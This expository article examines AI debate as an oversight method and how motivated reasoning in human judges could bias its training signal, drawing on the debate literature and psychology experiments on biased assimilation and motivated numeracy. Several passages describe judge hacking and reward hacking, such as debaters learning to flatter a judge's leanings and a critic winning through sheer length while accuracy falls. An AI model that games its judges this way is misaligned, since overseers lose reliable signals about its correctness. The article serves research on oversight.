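# Motivated reasoning and identity-protective cognition in human judges of moral debates

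## AI debate, its judges and the idea of motivated reasoning

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human or AI judge decides which side wins. Researchers proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. The verdict serves as the training signal, so the system learns to do more of whatever won. The method therefore depends on how judges weigh arguments, and psychologists have found that people often weigh them unevenly. Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a certain conclusion as well as by the wish to be accurate. If people judge moral debates in this way, training may favour the answers they prefer over the answers with better arguments.

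### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set the procedure out as a game:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

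In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that the experimenters can count how often the judge picks the right one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

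Debate is meant to help because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced, but only up to a point. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell a graceful one from a bad one, but a long plan or a technical argument may contain a flaw that the same person would never spot. Debate rewards an opponent for finding it. Irving and his co-authors give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow both points, even if they might not have thought of either.

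An analogy with computational complexity makes the idea more exact. Let H be the judge, a quick procedure that returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". A lone adviser wins on question *q* if there is some statement *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) = 1. With an opponent, the first debater needs an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible reply *y*. Each further round adds another reply. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But in the proof, the mathematician can choose H to fit the problem, which isn't possible when the judge is human. Whether debate works with human judges depends on what the researchers call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They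 regard this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model played both solver and critic, writing a solution and then criticising it, and a weaker model voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training pushed the model towards the responses that earned more. The reward did not reflect why the judge voted as it did. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer replies until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right.

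People are slower and more expensive than models, so Irving and his co-authors suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. The model would learn any consistent bias in those verdicts and apply it to debates that no person reads. They also noted that a trained system can give its answer without going on to debate it, in which case the user would not see an opponent's reply.

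Experimenters usually test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question the adviser. The adviser's answer is right half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline, using questions about a text that the judge could not see in full. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled them in 40% of cases. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show which method was better.

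### Reasoning towards a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with directional goals can reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together reasons for it that would look respectable to an outsider. A debate supplies such reasons for both answers, which should make it easier for a judge to reach the answer they prefer.

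People are usually unaware that such a goal is influencing their reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2011), in *Neutral Principles, Motivated Cognition, and Some Problems for Constitutional Law*, illustrates this with a 1950s study in which students from two colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams. The best predictor of whether a student agreed with a disputed call was whether it favoured their own college's team. The students wanted to be loyal to their colleges, but they did not consciously base their judgments on that wish.

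Identity-protective cognition is Kahan's term for motivated reasoning that aims to protect one's standing in, or bond with, a group that holds a certain view. People rely on families, congregations, parties and workplaces for material help and company. A member who agrees with a claim that contradicts the group's shared commitments can lose those ties. Members can also be hurt when outsiders accept the claim, since their own standing depends partly on the group's reputation. By comparison, being wrong about a public question often does an individual almost no harm.

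Kahan describes several ways the pressure works, some of which matter more in a debate than others. Biased search means looking for information that supports the group's position. A judge has little opportunity to do this with a finished transcript, but has more if allowed to question the debaters. Biased assimilation means crediting or dismissing evidence according to whether it suits the group, which a judge can do with any line of a transcript. People also tend to see members of their own group as more knowledgeable and honest than outsiders. An AI debater belongs to no congregation or party, but it can choose to quote people from the judge's group. Kahan expects careful thinkers to be better than others at interpreting technical material in their group's favor.

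Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people's perceptions of disputed facts follow the values of the groups they belong to. It defines the relevant groups by where their values fall on two scales. The first runs from hierarchy, the view that rank and settled roles should decide who gets what, to egalitarianism, which rejects that view. The second runs from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference, to communitarianism, the view that society owes its members care and may limit them for the common good. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss claims about environmental danger because accepting them would justify restrictions on the commerce and industry they value. Egalitarian communitarians already distrust commerce and industry, and are comfortable believing that both cause harm.

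Both groups in that example are judging a fact. Kahan writes that Americans are fighting a culture war "over facts, not values", and that they broadly agree on what the law is for. Cultural cognition theory therefore applies directly only to the factual premises of moral debates, such as whether a punishment deters or a safeguard works. It does not by itself establish whether people show the same bias when they weigh one moral reason against another.

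### One transcript, two verdicts

Suppose the question is whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults to die. The debater for "yes" argues that competent adults may decide how their lives end, and cites a survey from a country that allows this, in which few families reported any pressure on the patient. The debater for "no" replies that surveys miss this kind of pressure, since people who feel they are a burden seldom say so, and quotes a palliative-care doctor who has seen it happen.

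The first judge nursed her father through a painful death, and her closest friends campaign for the law. She sees the survey as solid evidence and the reply as an excuse for having none. The second judge works with disabled people and belongs to a church that opposes the law. He thinks the reply is obviously right, the survey is naive, and the doctor is the only witness who was in the room. Both judges read every word and try to be fair, and both would say they decided based on the arguments.

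The debater for "yes" earns 1 from the first judge and 0 from the second. If most judges in the pool resemble the first, a debater free to choose its opening answer will learn to open with "yes". A debater with an assigned answer can still learn which evidence and witnesses this pool believes.

Opposite verdicts do not prove motivated reasoning, however. The first judge may simply care more about choice and the second more about protecting people who are easily pressed, in which case neither has made a mistake. What the judges believed before the debate could also explain the difference by itself. Someone with good grounds for thinking that surveys miss pressure ought to discount this one, whatever their friends think. Psychologists use the term belief bias for rating an argument as better because one agrees with its conclusion, whatever the cause. The reward is the same in all these cases,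 but the remedy depends on the cause, since a measure aimed at group loyalty will do little about an ordinary prior belief.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the ideal judge as someone who has neutral prior beliefs and does not know which side the AI system favours. They add that real evaluators are unlikely to meet these conditions. Such judges would probably be hard to find for a debate on assisted dying.

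### No answer key

Irving and colleagues (2018) raised this problem when they proposed AI debate, in a section headed "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may be unable to correct it. A debate follows only one line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The paper also reports informal games in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, where people may not give up a mistaken first sentiment. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also asked whether debate's central claim holds beyond statements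 that are easy to fact-check.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. If a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone points the bias out, the debates could end up unbiased. But if the judge welcomes statements that reinforce an ethical bias, the best strategy would be to make such statements, and the debates could end up more biased than the judge was alone. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and harms below it, but they called this only an intuition and said nobody knew whether people are above or below the threshold. They wanted to find out through experiments with human debaters and judges.

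Government researchers have since taken up the programme. In the research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists "idiosyncratic priors" and "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in training signals, along with limited attention and flaws in reasoning. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a systematic error, such as a leaning that most judges share, remains, and a debater can learn it. The agenda also assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, but in a debate about assisted dying it is close to the point in dispute.

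*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including "biased and context-sensitive judgement" and, separately, "plural and contested values". In principle, training or better procedures could reduce the bias without resolving the disagreement about values. In a moral debate, it is hard to tell whether a judge's verdict comes from bias or from the judge's values. A related workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), goes further and argues that human values are not a fixed or observable target, because they vary between people and cultures, depend on context and change over time.

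In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained a model to score well with the same judge without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. Debate largely prevented this, but the team could detect the failure and confirm that debate prevented it only because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. If a model were trained on verdicts about assisted dying, its reward could rise in the same way, but researchers would have no comparable measure of its accuracy.

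Researchers have mostly tested AI debate on questions with known answers so that they can score the judges. Carro and colleagues, for example, asked about scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers and civilian spaceflight. They explain that the topics on which people hold the strongest prior beliefs, especially politically polarised ones, often lack an objective answer. There is therefore the least evidence on whether debate works for the topics where motivated reasoning should be strongest.

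Even when nobody knows the right verdict, researchers can test whether judges are consistent. Irving and Askell point to an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers around 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. Psychologists can test judgements of arguments in the same way, by giving people the same case with only the favoured side or group swapped. If the verdict changes, the judge has been inconsistent, though the test can't show which verdict was right.

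## What formal models predict when a judge prefers one conclusion

The two judges in the assisted-dying debate may have disagreed because they started from different beliefs, or because they gave the same evidence different weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, keeps these apart. If a judge thinks answer A has probability *p* of being right, the odds on A are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. In this form the rule is a sum:

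log-odds after the debate = log-odds before the debate + weight of the arguments

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if A were right than if A were wrong. The weight of the evidence is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.1 to the judge's log-odds that A is right, whatever those log-odds were before.

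Bayes' rule deals with claims that are true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are either, but the rule can still describe a judge of moral debates, because people hold moral views with more or less confidence and arguments can change that confidence.

### A strong prior or a slanted weighing

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines three Democrats and three Republicans reading a study which suggests that humans are causing climate change. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3 when they first read it. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% confidence that humans are the cause, and now thinks it more likely than not. Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3% and still thinks it very unlikely. The other two Republicans had read the study before and already taken it into account, so their beliefs don't change. The Democrats'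 average belief rises from 64% to 81% while the Republicans' stays at 26%, which moves the parties further apart even though nobody assessed the evidence in a biased way.

A judge can therefore give an argument full credit and still vote against it. Bias enters when something other than the quality of the evidence determines its weight. In confirmation bias, the prior belief determines the weight. Kahan's example is a person who is sure that humans are not warming the climate, hears that the National Academy of Sciences disagrees, and concludes that its members can't be experts. In politically motivated reasoning, the weight depends on whether accepting the evidence would move the person toward or away from their group's position. Both are compatible with Bayes' rule, which specifies how to update a belief once the evidence has a weight, but not how to determine that weight. Kahan points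 out that someone who weighs evidence only by their prior will never correct a mistaken belief, while someone whose prior only partly influences the weight will correct it more slowly than an unbiased person would.

Group loyalty can also produce both a judge's prior belief and the slanted weight the judge gives to evidence, which makes motivated reasoning look like confirmation bias. Experimenters have used unfamiliar issues to tell the two apart, because people have a group but no prior belief on those issues.

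However, a verdict reflects only the sum of a judge's prior belief and their assessment of the arguments. Take a debate in which the arguments, fairly weighed, favour A by 0.5 in log-odds. A sceptical judge starts at −1.5, or 18%, gives the arguments their full weight and finishes at −1.0, or 27%. A partisan judge starts undecided at 0 but dislikes A, subtracts 1.5 from its case and also finishes at 27%. If each then picks a winner, they will give the same verdict.

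More debate would distinguish the sceptic from the partisan. Suppose there are four such exchanges, each favouring A by 0.5. The sceptic finishes at +0.5 and leans towards A. The partisan, who subtracts 1.5 each time, finishes at −4.0, which is a belief in A of less than 2%. Longer debates would therefore help with the sceptic but make the partisan's judgement worse. To run this test on real judges, though, a researcher would have to know that the extra exchanges favoured A, and on a moral question the only way to find out is to ask another judge.

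### What a debater learns from a judge who leans

The effect on training is easiest to see with the two influences in one formula. Let *q* be A's advantage in argument and *c* the pull of congeniality, which can stand for the sceptic's prior or the partisan's slant. Suppose a judge votes for A with a probability equal to their final belief in it:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *c*))

With *q* = 0.5, A has the better case in all of these debates:

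| Judge | *c* | A wins | B wins | A's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| Hostile to A | −1.5 | 27% | 73% | −46 |
| Friendly to A | +1.5 | 88% | 12% | 76 |

Irving and colleagues saw an advantage in letting debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, because nobody then has to argue for something false. Suppose two equally skilled debaters each win half the time when they agree. If the opponent opens with B before the hostile judge, a debater wins 27% of the time by opening with A and 50% by opening with B. If the opponent opens with A, the debater wins 50% of the time with A and 73% with B. Opening with B is better in both cases, so both debaters learn to do it. The judge then never hears the case for A, and a user who sees two AI systems agree has no sign that anything went wrong.

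In general, both debaters learn to open with A when *q* + *c* is above zero and with B when it is below. The friendly judge gets the better-argued answer only by luck, because that judge would have rewarded A even if its arguments had been worse by up to 1.5. The hostile judge's pull towards B, at 46 points, is nearly twice as strong as the neutral judge's pull towards A.

Assigning the sides removes this incentive. A debater who argues for A half the time and B half the time wins 50% of debates on average, whatever the judge's leaning, and can't improve on that by switching. But the hostile judge still picks B in 73% of debates. If developers take the verdict as the answer, or train another model to predict it, they reproduce the judge's leaning.

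An assigned debater can also improve its chances by making its case more congenial to the judge. The formula adds *q* and *c*, so an equal increase in either has the same effect on the reward. Before the hostile judge, improving A's arguments by 0.5 raises its chance of winning from 27% to 38%. Making A's case sound more congenial by 0.5, perhaps by quoting someone the judge admires, raises it by the same amount. Training will therefore favour whichever kind of change is easier to find.

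A strong leaning also reduces how much a better argument raises a debater's chance of winning. For a small improvement, the gain is proportional to the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing. That product is 0.235 with the neutral judge and 0.105 with the friendly one, so both debaters gain less than half as much from arguing slightly better before the friendly judge.

Developers might try to correct for the leaning by comparing each debater with the usual win rate for its side. If A wins 27% of debates, they can infer that *q* + *c* is about −1, but not whether A has worse arguments and a neutral judge or better arguments and a hostile one. Subtracting the usual rate would remove the judge's prejudice against A along with any evidence that A deserved to lose. Without an answer key, the developers would have to decide how strong each side's case is.

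### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The founding assumption of AI debate is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which here means that the true answer has a positive *q*. But the truth wins more often than it loses only if this advantage is larger than any leaning against it. A lie that is easy to refute before a neutral reader might be almost impossible to refute before someone who wants to believe it.

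Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two AI agents argued over which digit an image showed by taking turns to reveal single pixels to a classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. OpenAI's intuition was that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The result is good evidence for images, but the agents could not reveal false pixels, and the set-up did not reward the classifier for favoring one digit over another.

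*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, weakens the result somewhat. It compared debate with consultancy as the agents grew more capable and the judge stayed the same. Accuracy fell under consultancy and held steady under debate, but debate barely did better than combining the judge's guesses over many random selections of pixels. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by limiting how far an agent could exploit the judge, and less by the mechanism in the PSPACE argument. When the judges were trained too, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

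Judging rules can strengthen the honest side, but they too depend on the judge. The 2018 proposal required judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, a rule that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* later dropped. The judge has to decide whether a debater has been caught, and a partisan judge may mistake an unwelcome truth for a lie. Irving and colleagues also wanted a debater to lose if any one of their points was flawed. They worried that a judge might go on believing a debater's emotionally convincing point even after the opponent showed that a weaker one was misleading.

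In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out when the truth wins in a simplified debate game. The world is a long list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers and then take turns revealing one feature each, for *N* rounds. The judge updates correctly on everything they reveal. A debater's reward rises the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief and the further away its opponent's is. Kovařík and Carey exclude false statements, reasoning that an opponent could point them out and the judge could check. Any failure therefore comes from which features the debaters choose to reveal.

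If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the judge reaches the true answer, because an honest debater has time to reveal all of them without help. With even one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question where this happens. Some are unfair because one side needs a longer argument. If an assisted-dying law is safe only when all ten of its safeguards work, the debater defending it has to show that all ten do, while the opponent only has to change the subject. On other questions, one debater can distract the judge by raising an alarming but unlikely problem, and the other has to use a turn to present the equally unlikely fact that solves it. Once the judge runs out of patience, their first impression decides the outcome, and for a judge with a leaning, that impression is likely to be the conclusion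 they prefer.

In one formal model of debate, the arguments are independent pros and cons. Both debaters do best to give an answer whose log-odds equal the judge's prior, plus the strongest evidence for, minus the strongest evidence against. Suppose the correct prior is 0, the strongest evidence for is worth 2.0 and the strongest evidence against is worth 1.5. Both debaters should then answer 62%. If the judge's prior is wrongly set at −1.5, both should answer 27%, even though they know the prior is wrong. Neither debater has lied, and the judge has correctly weighed what they revealed.

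A judge's wrong prior matters less when the debaters can reveal every feature that the answer depends on, because the judge can then work out the answer without relying on the prior. When the debaters offer pros and cons instead, the judge adds them to the prior, and only a large imbalance of evidence can outweigh it. Most moral debates look more like this second kind. A partisan judge would be a problem in both, since they would misread the features. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but they suggest modelling one as having a mistaken prior and warn that their worst cases might then become normal.

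Their paper also describes a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive for moral questions. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the check would miss a judge's consistent bias toward one conclusion. In the pros-and-cons game, the order makes no difference, whether the judge's prior is right or wrong.

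### Systematic errors and judge hacking

A shared leaning can reverse the result of a vote among many judges. Suppose 101 neutral judges read the debate in the worked example, each with a 62% chance of voting for A. A majority will back A more than 99% of the time. If all 101 share the hostile judge's leaning, a majority will back A less than one time in a million. The number of judges is therefore not enough reason to trust the result.

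How much training exploits such a leaning depends on how the debater's possible speeches differ. Suppose the debater drafts several versions of a speech, and training favours the one most likely to win. The versions vary in argument quality and in appeal to the judge's leaning. If the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width, half of the expected improvement comes from appealing to the leaning. If appeal to the leaning varies twice as widely as argument quality, its share is four-fifths. The case for a given answer can also only get so good. Once it reaches that limit, any further improvement in the win rate has to come from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, so the debater is then mostly judge hacking.

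This shows up even with little optimisation. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers had debaters make several attempts and kept the best one. Choosing from ten attempts improved accuracy by 20 to 40%, but also produced judge hacking in some cases. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is built into training a language model on its own judgments. Such training assumes that the model's verdicts track correctness, and Zhou finds that they don't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

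An opponent can expose some of these tricks. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, replacing the judge with a weaker one made training less robust, but letting the solver answer the critic recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The weaker judge had trouble following the mathematics but had no preferred answer. A rebuttal gives a confused judge or a fair-minded sceptic more information, but a partisan judge may discount it along with the other arguments.

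Carro and colleagues report that theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that more varied juries might reduce the risk. A judge who is reliable on nearly every question could still get many debates wrong if the debaters can steer the discussion to the few questions on which the judge is unreliable.

A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes debate rules that tolerate such errors. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the human's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed if the human were wrong on any set of questions of that size.

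Much depends on which questions the share is measured over. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could end up asking strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite worry, that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter. Questions about assisted dying make up far less than 1% of the questions people ask, so Bob could overwrite every human answer on the subject and leave Alice no unaltered ones to use in her argument.

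Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The larger team might well notice that a judge had misread the survey of bereaved families. But if its members shared the judge's view of assisted dying, their answers would probably agree with the judge's, and the estimate of ε would be too low.

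## Laboratory experiments on identity and the weighing of evidence

In a formal model, modelers can assume that a judge gives too little weight to arguments against their own views. To test whether people do this, psychologists give supporters and opponents of a policy the same evidence and compare how they evaluate it.

### The same evidence, read by two sides

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it.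 Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. A general preference for one method couldn't explain this, because the researchers varied which method went with which result. After reading evidence for both sides, as the judge of a debate does, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students rate arguments instead of studies, a task closer to judging a debate. They asked the students to set their own feelings aside and rate the strength of arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also spent longer on the ones they disagreed with, and used much of that time to think of objections. The bias was greatest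 among students who held strong views and those who knew most about politics.

Both results could come from ordinary prior beliefs about the policies. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues made this explanation less plausible by asking people what they saw. They showed 202 American adults a film of police breaking up a demonstration and asked them to decide, as jurors, whether the protesters had obstructed or threatened people. They told half of the viewers that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic and opposed abortion, and the other half that the protesters were outside a military recruitment office and opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers were more likely to see obstruction and threats when the cause they had been told about conflicted with their own values. Even here, a viewer who believed that one kind of protester was usually more aggressive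 might have used that belief to interpret an ambiguous shove.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, varied only which side a piece of evidence favored. He gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, and only 13% of the sample got this right. Everyone then read that psychologists believe the test is good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Some also read that people who accept climate change score better on it, and others that people who reject climate change do. Finally, everyone rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of these traits.

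| What people read about the test | Average rating by left-leaning people | Average rating by right-leaning people |
|---|---|---|
| Only that psychologists consider it valid | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate sceptics score worse | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score better | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Left- and right-leaning participants rated the test similarly until they heard who did well on it. The swing in ratings was similar on the left (0.86) and the right (0.75), so neither side was clearly more biased. The right-leaning group reacted mostly to the unwelcome result, and the welcome one barely raised their rating.

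People who did well on the test were sometimes more divided about it. Among those who read that sceptics score better, the gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans was 28 percentage points wider for people with two right answers than for people with none. Among those who read that sceptics score worse, it was only 8 points wider, which could easily be chance. Kahan took the results to support his view that careful thinkers are better at fitting evidence to their group's position, but only the first of these two comparisons supported it.

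### The skin-cream table

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), tested that view again with a problem that had a right answer. They recruited 1,111 American adults and told some of them about a trial of a new skin cream. One group of patients with a rash had used the cream for two weeks and another group had not. The participants saw how many patients in each group had got better or worse. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the counts, which they reused in their own experiment:

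| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the totals or percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

The right comparison is between the ratios of people who got better to people who got worse in each group. The ratio was about three to one among users and about five to one among non-users, so these figures suggest that the cream did harm. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. Some look along the top row, where 223 users got better and 75 got worse, and overlook the untreated patients, most of whom also got better. Others look down the first column, where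 223 people got better with the cream and 107 without it, and overlook the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

For other participants, the researchers swapped the two column headings but left the numbers in place. The correct answer was now that the cream helped, while both shortcuts led to the answer that it did harm. In every version, someone who took a shortcut got the wrong answer.

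The problem is hard enough that 59% of participants across the whole experiment answered wrongly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a willingness to think them through. Only 48% of those who scored in the top half got the skin-cream problem right, compared with 75% of those in the top tenth.

### The same numbers about gun control

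The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about crime. One row was for cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and the other was for cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had seen crime rise or fall. Only 57% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly.

Suppose the table shows that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without a ban and fell in 21. A numerate Republican takes a shortcut, concludes that bans increase crime, finds this plausible and stops. A numerate Democrat gets the same first impression, dislikes it and checks the percentages. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the data favour the ban. If the columns are swapped, the Republican has a reason to check instead. A less numerate person of either party may dislike the first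 impression just as much but can't find the mistake.

The results fit this account fairly well. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely partisans were to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The difference was 25 percentage points (margin of error ±10) for people who got three of the numeracy questions right, and 45 points (±14) for people who got seven right. When the right answer suited their politics, being more numerate raised conservative Republicans' chance of finding it by 21 points and liberal Democrats' by 32. When it didn't, the gains were 3 and 11 points, neither clearly different from zero.

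Even when their party's answer was right, less numerate participants chose it less often than more numerate ones did, so they were not just picking their party's answer.

The experiment supports two claims. The first is that people do worse when the right answer is uncongenial (a congeniality effect). The second, motivated numeracy, is that this effect is largest among the people who are best with numbers. The evidence for motivated numeracy was weaker from the start. It rests on the 20-point difference between 45 and 25 points, which had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

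### How well the congeniality effect has held up

Most of the larger follow-ups also found the congeniality effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, showed 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The table's four numbers were the same for everyone. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The original estimates were much larger, but they aren't directly comparable because they were predictions for people some way to the left or right of the average.

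The effect also appears when the arithmetic is easy. In an online experiment, 1,202 participants each answered six problems of this kind. The right answer would please liberals in two of them and conservatives in another two, and the last two had nothing to do with politics. Some participants got easy versions with round numbers and the totals filled in. They were still more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap was about as large as with the hard versions. Many of those who got the easy problems wrong could presumably have seen the right answer. They may have rejected the data, or said what they believed about the world instead of what the table showed.

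But the effect doesn't appear on every political subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues used the table problem to ask 1,114 people about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic, whichever answer was right. On some topics, participants as a whole did much better when the data supported one answer than when the data supported the other.

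In the original experiment, too, people were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that gun bans increased crime, even after allowing for politics and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to be ineffective. Comparing the parties can't reveal a leaning they share, and drawing debate judges from both wouldn't cancel it out.

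### Are the ablest reasoners the most biased?

The dispute over motivated numeracy began with a small study, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), in which Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman gave students several problems like the skin-cream one, then showed them competing interpretations of the data. They found motivated reasoning overall, but no sign that it was stronger in more numerate students, and reported a failure to replicate Kahan's result.

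Kahan objected that Ballarini and Sloman's sample was too small, and too uniform in politics and numeracy, to test his finding. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces his emails with them. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a word other than "replication". Sloman at first accepted that they had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's, but then stood by the published claim, saying that they had made up for the small sample by giving each person more problems.

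The psychologist Mark Brandt, in a guest post on Kahan's website, explained why this doesn't work. Giving each person more problems makes it easier to detect differences between problems, but motivated numeracy is a difference between people. Ballarini and Sloman had only 66 students, about 1% of them conservative. Brandt wanted a replication to follow the original methods as closely as possible and to have enough participants for a precise estimate. He thought we could learn little about motivated numeracy from the study, but he found it interesting that the more numerate students were more likely to change their interpretation after seeing a competing one. An opponent in a debate is supposed to produce roughly this effect, but the result comes from the same small sample.

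A reader of the blog post gave an example of how a small replication can mislead. One researcher compares two groups with 60 people in all and gets a statistically significant result (*p* = .03). Another repeats the experiment with 20 people, gets *p* = .25 and announces a failure to replicate. The difference between the groups, relative to how much people vary, is almost the same in both experiments, but the second researcher tested too few people to be sure of it.

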